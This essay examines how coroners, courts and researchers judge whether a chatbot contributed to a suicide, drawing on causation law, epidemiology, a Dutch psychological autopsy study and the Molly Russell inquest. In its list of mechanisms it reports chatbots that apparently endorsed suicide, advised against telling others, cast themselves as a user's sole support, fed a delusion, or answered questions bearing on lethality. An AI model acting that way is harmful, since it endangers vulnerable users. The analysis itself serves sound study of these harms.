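# Judging whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide or self-harm

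## What it means to say that a conversation contributed to a death

Chatbots are computer programs that reply to written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, will discuss almost anything; others, such as Replika, play the part of a friend or partner. Some users tell chatbots that they want to die. When one of these users later dies by suicide, relatives sometimes find the conversations and ask whether the chatbot's replies contributed to the death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, by Ayanian, describes three lawsuits over deaths, filed against OpenAI between August and December 2025, including one by the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine. Ayanian expects the claims of negligence and wrongful death to depend on causation.

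The dispute in such cases is seldom about whether the person talked to a chatbot before dying. It concerns a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one specified thing, such as the chatbot's replies, had been different. Nobody can observe that alternative. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains that this is true of medicine generally, since a given person at a given time either receives a treatment or does not, and the outcome under the other condition cannot be observed. Any answer therefore rests on inference, and how strong that inference must be depends on who is asking.

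### A coroner, a court and a researcher

A coroner in England and Wales investigates one death and must record who died, and how, when and where. The Chief Coroner's *Conclusions*, a chapter of the guidance for coroners, separates how sure the coroner must be from how much the conduct must have contributed. The coroner must find it more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities") that the conduct contributed to the death, but it need only have done so "more than minimally, negligibly or trivially". A coroner who is 55 per cent sure of a modest contribution can therefore record it, while one who is 40 per cent sure of a large contribution generally cannot, although inquests that examine the state's duty to protect life can also record possible causes. The same civil standard applies to the conclusion that a death was a suicide, which the UK Supreme Court settled by three votes to two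 (Jones, 2020, *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire*). The coroner's conclusion must not appear to decide anyone's civil liability.

A civil court decides whether a defendant owes damages, and the plaintiff carries the burden of proof. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) is the instruction on cause that the state's judges read to juries. According to its notes, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause. A mere possibility is not enough, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

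Researchers estimate how much the rate of suicide or self-harm among people who use chatbots differs from the rate the same people would have had without them, and report the uncertainty around that estimate. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe this as measuring an effect rather than working through a list of criteria to decide whether one exists. By custom, many researchers call an effect established only when a 95 per cent interval around the estimate excludes zero effect, which is a much stricter standard than "more likely than not". A study can fall short of that standard while its evidence still suggests harm, and Höfler warns that a non-significant result often fails to rule out even a strong relation. So a researcher may be right to report that nobody has demonstrated an effect, even if a coroner is also right to find that a chatbot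 probably contributed to one death.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

A but-for cause of a death is something without which the death would not have happened when it did. A contributory cause is one of several factors that together brought about the death, though it may not be the main one. California juries also use the term "substantial factor", which means a contributor to the harm that is more than remote or trivial.

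The "substantial factor" test owes its present standing to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Damechie Mitchell, a twelve-year-old who could not swim, drowned in 1985 on a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The judge's instruction had used that term and stated a but-for test in language that few jurors could follow. In one experiment that the court cited, 23 per cent of people misunderstood "proximate cause", and some thought it meant "approximate cause". The court worried more that the word "proximate" leads jurors to focus on whatever is nearest to the harm in space or time. It disapproved the instruction and preferred the one that asks about a substantial factor.

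The worry applies with some force to suicide, where the nearest cause is always the dead person's own act. A jury that looked only there would never reach a chatbot, a bully or a negligent hospital. (Whether the act legally ends everyone else's responsibility is a separate matter, which lawyers discuss under the name of superseding cause.)

The "substantial factor" test is mostly no looser than the but-for test. The Supreme Court of California held that the substantial factor test includes the but-for test, and the present jury instruction has an optional sentence telling jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The notes to the instruction also warn against misuse of the test by defendants who are plainly a but-for cause but argue that their share was too small to count. Even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it did cause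 the harm. A chatbot company therefore could not defeat a claim merely by showing that depression mattered more than the chatbot did. It would need jurors to doubt that the chatbot's replies made any difference, or to consider their part trivial.

### Several causes at once

The but-for test is hard to apply to suicide because suicide rarely has one cause. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven studies, cites earlier work in which predictions from the traditional risk factors were only slightly better than chance. To apply the test, an investigator has to judge what would have happened without one factor. When depression, a break-up, weeks of bad sleep and a chatbot all affect one another, nobody knows how to do that with much confidence. And if several factors each pass the test, there is no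 answer to which one "really" caused the death.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce an outcome, though other sets could produce it too. For example, a short circuit that starts a house fire is not enough on its own, because the fire also needs something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. But those other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit. Rothman's model of component causes is a close counterpart in epidemiology. Höfler illustrates it with cholera, which a person does not get from drinking contaminated water unless other factors are present too.

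Suppose a man has long-standing depression, has just lost his job, has told nobody, and spends a night with a chatbot whose replies agree that things are hopeless. If all of these factors together were enough to cause his death that night, and the others without the replies were not, the replies were a cause of it, and so was the lost job. Dividing the death into percentages makes no sense, because removing any one factor would have prevented it. Rothman and Greenland add that the strength of one factor depends on how common the others are. The same replies could leave nearly every user unharmed but be decisive for a few who already have the other factors, and they would look more dangerous in a lonelier population.

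The but-for test gives the wrong result when there is more than one sufficient cause. If a chatbot and an online forum both urged a person on, and either alone would have been enough, the test would clear them both. *Mitchell* repeats the established exception: a defendant does not escape liability just because the same harm would have occurred anyway. The notes to the California instruction extend the exception to three or more causes when some of them together would have been enough without the rest. Lawyers use it in asbestos and tobacco cases. It may be less useful in suicide cases, since it is hard to imagine evidence showing that either influence would have been enough by itself.

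The other kind is the hastened death. Everyone dies eventually, so a but-for test that ignored timing would find that nothing ever causes a death. Höfler notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if, without it, the event would not have happened at all or would have happened later. *Tainton v HM Senior Coroner for Preston and West Lancashire* (2016) concerned a prisoner whose cancer diagnosis was delayed by failings that medical staff admitted. His mother went to court because the coroner had not let the inquest jury consider whether those failings significantly hastened his death. The time lost to a late cancer diagnosis may be months, but the distinction is less stable with suicide, because a suicidal crisis often passes and a person who gets through the night may live for decades.

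### Compared with what?

A counterfactual is incomplete until someone states the alternative. Höfler gives the example of a drug trial, where comparing a drug with a placebo measures a different effect from comparing it with an older drug. Another example, which Höfler takes from the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, concerns a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. How much longer he would have lived if he had not died of it depends on what would have prevented that death. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease would have been lower too, and he might have lived many more years. If chemotherapy had cured his cancer, he would still have had the higher risk of heart disease.

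Imagining what would have happened without the chatbot raises the same difficulty, because the person might have talked to a sister, gone to sleep, or sat alone with the same thoughts. Comparing against no chatbot is natural for a researcher who wants to know whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides, because it counts the good they do along with the harm. A court usually makes a narrower comparison. In the California instruction, "conduct" means the culpable act or omission behind the claim, so the question is what would have happened if the company had offered the same chatbot with better safeguards.

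That narrower comparison is easier to study. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that took simulated conversations and continued each one twice from the first reply that scored as seriously concerning, once with that reply unchanged and once with a calmer reply in its place. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the altered version. This is counterfactual evidence of a kind that nobody can have about a human life, but the outcome measured was more chatbot text, and no person was at risk.

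*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots responded in nearly the same way when a user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, but varied widely once the user declined help. Newer versions of the same chatbots were less persistent than older ones in suggesting help. For a death that followed a conversation with a newer version, "better safeguards" could therefore mean those of the previous model, at least in this respect, rather than those of an imaginary product.

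When the complaint is about the information a chatbot supplied, the right comparison is a search engine. The chatbot may have changed nothing if the person could have found the same facts online in seconds, though a search engine does not talk like a friend or keep a conversation going for weeks. Another comparison is with a human friend, who may miss signs or say the wrong thing but can also drive over to the house. The same conversation might be harmful compared with a friend, neutral compared with a search engine, and helpful compared with talking to no one. Experts who disagree about whether a chatbot "contributed" may have different comparisons in mind.

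### How a conversation could matter

Claims about chatbots and suicide also tend to lump together several mechanisms that call for different evidence. A conversation could matter by:

- supplying information that makes an attempt more likely or more dangerous. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a test in which researchers put thirty questions, a hundred times each, to three commercial chatbots. All three declined the questions that experts had rated very high in risk, but two of them gave direct answers to some questions that bore on how lethal an attempt would be;
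- encouraging the person, by endorsing the decision or treating it as noble. The parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege in one of the suits that Ayanian describes that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness and suicide;
- discouraging disclosure to others, for instance by advising against telling a parent or doctor;
- displacing relationships, which needs no bad advice at all, only hours that would have gone to other people. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots which soonest stopped suggesting outside help also tended to cast themselves as the user's source of support;
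- feeding a delusion. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intense conversation with a chatbot named Eliza, and argues that his reported behaviour is hard to explain unless he believed, at least implicitly, that it was conscious. The inference comes from reports of the case, and the authors concede that systematic clinical documentation is scarce;
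- failing to interrupt a crisis. Of 29 commercial chatbot agents in one evaluation that Elbarbary and colleagues review, none met the criteria for an adequate response. Since this is an omission, the counterfactual has two steps: what a good reply would have been, and whether the person would have acted on it;
- protecting the person. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3 per cent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

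The last figure is self-reported by users, with no comparison group. It still matters for the calculation below because no inquest or lawsuit would record a prevented death. The mechanisms can also occur together. A chatbot might help someone stay alive for months and then harm them on one bad night.

### From many people to one

Lawyers and epidemiologists distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause this kind of harm in people, from specific causation, whether it caused the harm to a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, uses smoking as its example. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill found that men who smoked ten to twenty cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers, which was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. According to the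 chapter, epidemiology cannot establish whether smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer, but courts still use group studies to answer that question.

The bridge that courts use is the relative risk (RR), which is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among comparable people who were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people confide in a chatbot over a year and 30 of them die by suicide, while 20 die among 100,000 comparable people who do not. The relative risk is 30/20, or 1.5. Ten of the thirty deaths are in excess of what one would have expected, and the general formula for that share is

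(RR − 1) / RR = (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 = 1/3.

Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction among the exposed. If nothing distinguishes the thirty people from one another, it seems natural to say that each death has a one-in-three chance of being due to the chatbot, and to call that figure the probability of causation. A court that needs more than 50 per cent would then reject all thirty claims, even though ten of the people would have lived without the chatbot. At a relative risk of 3 there would be sixty deaths, and the same court would uphold all sixty claims, even though twenty of the people would have died anyway. The probability exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2, which is why American courts have often used a doubling of the risk as their criterion. Some compensation schemes also use this method. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing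 radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that Korea has calculated such probabilities for workers' claims since 2005.

Greenland and his fellow epidemiologist James Robins object to treating this fraction as the probability for an individual. As Höfler explains their argument, the fraction captures deaths that would not otherwise have occurred but can miss deaths that the exposure brought forward. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example in which A and B are exposed to something and each has an unexposed twin. A dies early in the study, and A's twin dies later but before the study ends. B and B's twin survive. One of the two exposed people and one of the two unexposed people have died, so the relative risk is 1 and the fraction is zero. Yet the exposure hastened A's death, so the probability that it was a cause of that death is 100 per cent.

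The fraction is therefore a minimum, even when the groups are comparable. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking, concludes from this that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show that causation was unlikely. In the invented example, "one third" should read "at least one third".

Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, calls Greenland's objections speculative. It argues that the burden of proof stays with whoever asserts the cause, and that where there is serious evidence of an unusual pattern of risk, researchers can study the relevant subgroup and compute its relative risk. This seems right about who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't make a lower bound on the probability of causation an estimate of that probability.

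Statistics about groups also leave out what is known about the individual. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Cause of death, survivability and statistics* describes an English case in which the Divisional Court accepted survival rates as part of the evidence but held that they cannot prove causation on their own. The court must look at the circumstances of the person who died. In a chatbot case, the most important of these is the conversation itself.

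The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the individual question as the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the exposure, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that it equals (RR − 1)/RR only under two assumptions. The first is that there is no confounding, meaning that the exposed and unexposed groups would have fared alike under the same conditions. The second is that the exposure never prevents the outcome in anyone. Without the second assumption, the formula gives only a lower limit, and the upper limit for an outcome as rare as suicide is 1.

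*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) points out that the assumption of no prevention is doubtful for most things that act on varied people. It is especially doubtful for chatbots. In the example of 30 deaths against 20, the chatbot may have saved ten of the twenty people who would have died without it and led to the deaths of twenty others. The total would still be 30 and the relative risk 1.5, but the chatbot would be a but-for cause of twenty of the thirty deaths, so every claim would pass the 50 per cent threshold. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that saved ten people and led ten others to their deaths would show no effect in a population study, so evidence that chatbots are harmless on balance would not settle an inquest into a particular death.

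Tian and Pearl also show how much can be learned by combining two kinds of data. In their imaginary lawsuit, a Mr A has died after taking a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients on the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the usual formula attributes 12.5 per cent of deaths among users to the drug. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both of the users who died would otherwise have lived, and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent. Tian and Pearl contrived the figures to make the point, and the reasoning needs a trial and a record of ordinary use that describe the same population.

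Sometimes it is unclear whether the exposure took place. A family may know that a daughter used a chatbot but not whether she ever mentioned suicide to it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) handles this by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability of exposure, given that the outcome occurred. If the probability of causation is 60 per cent and the probability of exposure is 70 per cent, the product is 42 per cent. A claim that requires more than 50 per cent would then fail, though it would have succeeded if records had confirmed the exposure.

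### Confounding by distress

The invented figures so far have assumed comparable groups, but people who confide in chatbots are unlikely to be comparable with people who do not. Of the 1,006 Replika users in the survey that Elbarbary and colleagues review, 90 per cent were lonely. People already in crisis are more likely to confide in a chatbot, which can create the false appearance that the chatbot had an effect. This is called confounding by distress. Similarly, hospitals have higher death rates than hotels largely because their patients are already ill.

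The error can be large. Suppose the observed rates are still 30 and 20 deaths per 100,000, but the people who confided in the chatbot were more distressed to begin with and would have died at a rate of 28 without it. The chatbot then accounts for a net two deaths in thirty, or about 7 per cent, instead of the 33 per cent the formula gave. If their rate without it would have been 36, the chatbot prevented more deaths than it caused, yet the relative risk would still be 1.5.

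Tian and Pearl correct the fraction by adding a term, again assuming that the exposure never prevents a death. The term is the death rate among the unexposed minus the rate the whole population would have had without the exposure, all divided by the proportion of the population who were exposed and died. If half the population confides in chatbots, the term in the case with a rate of 28 is (20 − 24)/15, or about −0.27, which lowers the fraction from 0.33 to 0.07. When the outcome is rare, the divisor is small, so a slight difference between the groups can change the result greatly.

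Measuring distress and comparing equally distressed people only partly solves the problem, because distress and chatbot use can affect each other. Distress on Monday may lead to a long conversation on Tuesday, which changes the distress on Wednesday, which prompts the next conversation. Höfler describes this kind of feedback in treatments that vary over time, where the same variable is a confounder at one moment and a step in the causal chain at another. Researchers need to adjust for distress to avoid blaming the chatbot for an illness that came first, but if they also adjust for the distress that the conversations produced, they remove some of the effect they are trying to measure. Statistical methods for such feedback exist, but they need repeated measurements of the same people and cannot correct for factors that nobody measured.

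An investigator of a single death should expect to find a chat log full of despair whether or not the chatbot did any harm, because despair may be what led the person to use it. The user's messages alone are therefore weak evidence about cause. The chatbot's replies are better evidence, as are any changes that followed them, such as a vague intention becoming definite or the user no longer mentioning a plan to tell a parent.

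## A Dutch psychological autopsy of suicides by young people

Before there were chat logs to read, investigators tried to understand a suicide by asking the people closest to the person who had died. A psychological autopsy does this in a structured way, using interviews and records to reconstruct the person's life and state of mind. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (2003), a systematic review, calls it the most direct technique available for examining how particular antecedents relate to suicide.

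Shneidman's *The Psychological Autopsy* traces the method to 1958, when Theodore Curphey, the chief medical examiner-coroner of Los Angeles County, was frustrated by deaths that his staff could not classify. A death certificate allows for natural death, accident, suicide or homicide, and Shneidman estimates that 5 to 20 per cent of deaths needing certification do not clearly fit any one of these. With Norman Farberow and Robert Litman of the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center, Shneidman interviewed people who had known the dead person to find out whether that person had meant to die. Later researchers and expert witnesses used the same kind of interview in cases that were plainly suicides, to find out why the person had died by suicide. That is harder than establishing what one person intended at one time, because identifying a cause requires judging what would have happened without it.

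### Thirty-five deaths in 2017

The suicide rate among Dutch people aged 10 to 19 rose from 2.6 per 100,000 in 2016 to 4.0 in 2017. The Ministry of Health asked researchers led by 113 Suicide Prevention, an Amsterdam organisation, to investigate. *A multi-method psychological autopsy study on youth suicides in the Netherlands* (Mérelle, Van Bergen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they reached the families. Coroners searched their records for the 81 young people who had died and wrote to the family doctors, who told the parents about the study. The parents who agreed then approached friends, siblings, teachers and care professionals. The researchers never reached the parents in 22 cases, and 35 of the other 59 families took part.

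Interviewers visited the parents at home for two to three hours in 2019. They began with an open question about what had led to the young person's suicidal behaviour, then asked about the last weeks of life, and only then asked about set topics such as health care, sexuality, and social media and games. Six researchers developed a list of codes (labels for passages about the same subject), and a second coder checked every transcript.

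For a later paper, *Social media use of adolescents who died by suicide*, Balt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) recoded the full transcripts of the 37 interviews with parents and 18 with peers to learn how they made sense of social media in the young person's life and death. The interviewers didn't ask about chatbots, since OpenAI released ChatGPT three years after the interviews. But social media posed much the same problem for an investigator as chatbots do, because the activity was private, the parents knew only part of it, and it could both help and harm the same person.

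All 35 young people, 18 girls and 17 boys aged 14 to 19, used social media. Fifteen of them, mostly boys, used it as a practical tool for messages and birthdays. It mattered a good deal in the daily lives of the other twenty. Relatives and friends described fourteen as dependent on it, anxious when offline and upset when peers did not respond. They connected the time spent online with bad sleep, loneliness and trouble at school, but did not blame it directly for suicidal thoughts. Thirteen young people, twelve of them girls, had looked for support in online communities and found distressing material there, including images of self-harm. Some parents thought recommendation algorithms had made this worse by supplying more of whatever their child searched for. A few young people had built what one friend called a suicidal identity, and were afraid of who they would be if they recovered.

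Relatives and friends of ten young people stressed that social media had helped by offering recognition, stories of recovery and the sense of not being alone. It also connected girls living in clinics with people outside, away from the distress of fellow patients. Respondents saw a direct relation between social media and the death only where someone had suffered severe bullying or sexual victimisation online. Otherwise they mostly thought that social media had amplified existing troubles.

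The counts depend on which families took part. Boys accounted for 62 per cent of the deaths in this age group nationally but just under half of the sample. Twelve of the eighteen girls and one of the seventeen boys had come across distressing material, which is 37 per cent of the sample. Weighting by the national proportions of boys and girls lowers this to about 29 per cent. That estimate still assumes that the families who took part resembled those who did not.

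They also depend on how researchers ask. The parents of seven young people reported online bullying in questionnaires, whereas the interviews yielded four cases. Mérelle and colleagues conclude that online challenges, in which young people dare one another to carry out tasks, played a role in two of the deaths. Balt and colleagues, using the same interviews, report that no respondent attributed a death to such a challenge. Mérelle and colleagues are presumably giving their own judgement, and Balt and colleagues that of the relatives. When a study is said to have "found" a contributing factor, the finding may be either kind of judgement.

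### From interviews to a cause

Other psychological autopsies rely more on documents. *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide* describes two or three interviews with each informant, 6 to 18 months after the death, which investigators checked against hospital files and, where they existed, diaries. Informants still disagree. In the Dutch study, parents said that their child's search for a sexual identity had not been important, while some friends and mentors described rejection and bullying. Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018) studied this problem in living people in *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*. They interviewed 416 people and two informants for each, then checked six ways of combining the informants' reports against what the people said about themselves.

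Once the facts are in order, the investigator builds a timeline. *The Psychological Autopsy*, a 1995 article by Jacobs and Klein-Benheim with the same title as Shneidman's chapter, describes a product liability case in which a healthy man of 39 with no psychiatric history received a severe electric shock from a new drill. Afterwards he was forgetful, disoriented and listless, and his doctor prescribed an antidepressant. He died by suicide about five weeks after the accident. The psychological autopsy's conclusion, that the shock had led to depression and the depression to suicide, rested mainly on the abrupt change in a man who had been well. Few chatbot cases will be as clear, because use tends to build up gradually and may begin when the person is already unhappy.

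The last step, weighing the factors, is the weakest. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim also describe a bank executive who died by suicide after a meeting at which colleagues criticised the bank's management. He left a note about his fears for his family's wealth. Under Massachusetts law, his estate could claim compensation only if a work injury had left him of unsound mind. The psychological autopsy found no mental disorder, but it identified a vulnerability in his personality as the proximate cause of his death. If he would have lived had the bank prospered, though, the trouble at work was also a but-for cause. Nothing in the interviews could show that his personality was the cause and his work was not, so an expert who says so is going beyond the evidence.

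### Adding a comparison group

Without a comparison group, a psychological autopsy cannot show whether something found among the people who died was unusual. Mérelle and colleagues had no time to recruit such a group. In *Introducing the psychological autopsy methodology checklist*, Conner, Chapman and colleagues call psychological autopsies with controls the research standard for studying recent risk factors after death.

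Suppose that researchers had also studied 35 comparable living teenagers, and that social media mattered in daily life to ten of them, against twenty of the 35 who died. The odds would be 20 to 15 among the dead and 10 to 25 among the living, which gives

odds ratio = (20/15) / (10/25) ≈ 3.3.

When an outcome is as rare as suicide and the controls are well chosen, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. If social media had mattered to 25 of the living teenagers, the ratio would be about 0.5, and the same twenty deaths would be evidence that social media was associated with a lower risk of suicide instead of a higher one. Distress would confound either result unless the controls were as troubled as those who died.

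The choice of controls also creates difficulties. In *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis*, researchers asked relatives about the people who had died but asked the living controls about themselves, so some of the difference between the groups may come from who was answering. Interviewing the controls' relatives would remove this problem, but grief would still affect the answers of the bereaved relatives. *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers* (2012), a Norwegian study of 41 suicides by people under 16, used both a community sample and young people who had died in accidents as controls. The parents of accident victims are also bereaved, and have probably gone over their child's last weeks just as often. But young people who die in accidents may take more risks than most, which could affect the comparison.

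### Grief, hindsight and the hidden account

The people interviewed may have misremembered, since every Dutch interview took place more than a year after the death, and some took place two and a half years after. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim cite work by the psychiatrist David Brent in which the delay before an interview made no difference to the symptoms parents reported, but Brent looked only at delays of two to six months.

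Forgetting may matter less than the need to explain. Balt and colleagues concede that relatives wanted to find reasons and that the interview prompted them for risk factors, so they may have overestimated the harm from social media. Parents can also exaggerate a child's symptoms out of guilt, or play them down because they idealise the child. They may find a cause outside the family easier to live with than one inside it. In almost half of the Dutch cases, parents said that their child had seemed to be getting better shortly before the death, and Mérelle and colleagues describe these good days as farewells in retrospect. Some probably were, but others may have been ordinary good days that took on a meaning afterwards.

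Interviewers have the same problem. In *Suicide warning signs that are challenging to recognize*, a study of 36 Korean adolescents, the interviewers had no prior information about the young people, which helps guard against forming a theory of a particular case in advance, but they still knew the outcome of every case. A study with controls can reduce this problem a little if a panel rates written summaries that omit the outcome.

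The most serious weakness for a question about chatbots is that informants may never have seen the behaviour at issue. Five of the Dutch girls had a second social media account, unknown to their parents, where they shared images of self-harm. In fifteen cases parents said that the police had checked their child's phone or computer and found nothing remarkable, though some added that their child knew how to delete the traces. Friends knew more than parents, but the parents chose which friends the researchers met, and thirteen parents could not or would not involve anyone else. *Is there still a place for psychological autopsy in suicide research?* (2024), a review of 22 papers, adds "invisible informants" to the method's known limitations, and these would seem to include online friends whom the family never met.

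The psychologist Heidi Hjelmeland and colleagues made a more radical objection in 2012. They challenged the common claim, based largely on psychological autopsies, that about nine in ten people who die by suicide had a mental disorder. (*Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides*, a meta-analysis, put the figure at 87.3 per cent.) A diagnosis depends on questions about inner states, such as whether the person felt worthless, and they argued that a relative cannot reliably answer most of these questions. They concluded that researchers should stop using the method to diagnose the dead.

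Defenders of psychological autopsies point to studies that test how well the findings agree with other evidence. *A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut* cites one in which informants agreed with people's own reports of suicide attempts in 81 to 100 per cent of cases. In another, researchers compared psychological autopsy diagnoses of 131 people with diagnoses clinicians had made while those people were alive. The kappa coefficient, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.84 for most mental disorders and 0.65 for a group consisting mainly of personality disorders.

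These are good figures, and they answer part of the objection. But relatives could repeat a diagnosis they had heard from the doctor, and other people often witness suicide attempts. None of these tests measured whether informants can judge what caused a death, or what somebody typed into a phone at night. Hjelmeland's group still recommended interviews, in qualitative studies with several informants for each death. The Dutch team did something close to this, and for its open first question it cites a Norwegian study that Hjelmeland co-wrote. On this view, the Dutch interviews are good evidence of how the people around a young person understood the death, but much weaker evidence of why it happened.

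### What an American court accepted

Courts have sometimes asked for the stronger conclusion. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a mother appealed to the Florida District Court of Appeal against convictions that included child abuse. She had made her seventeen-year-old daughter work as a strip dancer, and the girl had died by suicide. The prosecution's expert was Douglas Jacobs, who later wrote the article with Klein-Benheim. He had studied school, police and medical records and witnesses' testimony, but had never met the girl or interviewed any of the trial witnesses. In his opinion, the girl's relationship with her mother was a "substantial contributing factor" in her decision to kill herself.

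The court upheld the convictions. It found enough evidence that psychiatrists accepted the method, and it left the jury to judge the method's reliability because such opinions are subjective. It saw no difference between this testimony and a psychiatrist's opinion on whether a defendant had been sane or someone had been competent to make a will. But those opinions describe a state of mind, while Jacobs gave an opinion about a cause. He and Klein-Benheim later said that without the exploitation and the hopelessness it produced, she would not have died when she did.

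*Jackson* did not make such evidence admissible in every case. In *Sysyn v. State*, Judge Klein (2000) wrote for the same court, upholding a trial judge's refusal to hear a psychologist. The defendant had killed a woman and wanted the psychologist to testify that the victim was suicidal, so that the defence could argue she had provoked her own death. Klein wrote that the expert's opinion in *Jackson* bore directly on the charge, but that the psychologist's opinion in *Sysyn* was not relevant enough. In both cases the court deferred to the trial judge's discretion, so neither decision settles how good the method is.

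Since 1993, federal judges have had to assess the reliability of scientific testimony themselves, partly by considering whether a technique has a known error rate. Jacobs and Klein-Benheim expected psychological autopsies to do well under this rule. The agreement studies provide something like an error rate for diagnoses, but it is hard to see how anyone could get one for opinions about cause, because nobody can check those opinions against the truth.

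### Reading the log and asking the family

Jacobs and Klein-Benheim defend using documents by arguing that records from around the time of a death can be more reliable than interviews months later. The argument is stronger for a chat log, which is dated, is in the person's own words and does not depend on a relative's memory. A log can show whether thoughts of suicide came before or after heavy use of the chatbot, and what the chatbot replied. It may also record what the person hid from everyone else. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, make a similar case for social media, private messages and search histories, which together allow investigators to follow someone's emotional state over time. Their review does not discuss chatbots, and they warn that investigators can mistake statistical patterns in such data for causes.

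Hindsight can change how people read a chat log, even though the log itself stays the same. Someone who knows the outcome will notice the dark passages in a year of conversation and pass over the homework. The log may also be unrepresentative because the person opened the chatbot only on bad nights, and it won't include the argument at dinner, the missed medication or the friend who called. People also write things to chatbots that they don't mean. They draft fiction, play characters and test how the program will respond, so the same sentence could be a plan or a line for a story, and a friend may know which it was.

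A long log is also slow to read, so investigators will be tempted to have a language model read it for them. Balt, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, tested Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on 38 interviews from a different Dutch study. When asked whether a passage dealt with a given topic, the model matched the human coders 84 per cent of the time. It was best on concrete details and worst on topics such as behaviour in the last months (62 per cent) and earlier communication about suicide (64 per cent), where it often marked a topic as present when the coders had not. Two researchers rated about 80 per cent of its summaries adequate or good, though some contained invented material. Newer models would very likely do better than Llama 3, which dates from 2024, but it was weakest on the subjects that matter most here.

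The log and the interviews each cover part of what the other misses, provided that one does not contaminate the other. A mother who has read the log will remember the spring through it. Where possible, then, interviewers should take her account first and show her the log at a second meeting. They should see friends separately, and ask all informants:

- which chatbots the person used, on which devices and accounts, and who knew about it at the time;
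- when the use began or grew, and what else was going on in those weeks;
- what the person used it for, and whether that included stories, role-play or seeing what it would say;
- whether the person ever repeated a chatbot's reply, or gave it as a reason for doing something or for not seeing someone;
- whom the person used to confide in, and whether that changed;
- whether a conversation ever helped, for instance by getting the person through a night or persuading them to call somebody;
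- what the person did after particular conversations whose dates the log supplies;
- what the informant knew before the death, and what came later from the log, the news or a lawyer.

The question about help matters because the Dutch interview put risk factors first, which Balt and colleagues think may have obscured the support young people found online. In a study with controls, the controls' relatives should answer the same questions. Otherwise researchers won't know whether a secret account or a month of late-night conversations is unusual among living teenagers.

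## British inquests into online material and ChatGPT

Coroners can hear a family's account, study a digital record and question the companies in the same case. All three happened at the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a fourteen-year-old from north London who died in November 2017. She had spent months looking at posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. Executives of Meta, which owns Instagram, and of the picture-sharing site Pinterest gave evidence under oath. This was the first time either company had done so in a British court, according to the BBC's *Prince William makes online safety plea after Molly Russell verdict*.

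### The wording of the Russell conclusion

The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded in September 2022 that it would not be safe to record a suicide. Inverness Courier's *Molly Russell inquest* prints his remarks in full. He said that Molly died from an act of self-harm while she had depression and was suffering "the negative effects of online content". He thought it likely that the material had affected her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

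This is almost word for word the test of cause that coroners apply. Walker's remarks name no company. Section 10 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* bars a coroner from appearing to decide a named person's criminal liability or anyone's civil liability. The Chief Coroner reads this ban narrowly, since a finding of fact does not decide liability, however blunt its wording. Walker could therefore say that some of the sites were "not safe". Molly's family said afterwards that technology platforms had now been formally held responsible for a child's death. That may be a fair moral reading, but a coroner has no power to hold a platform legally responsible.

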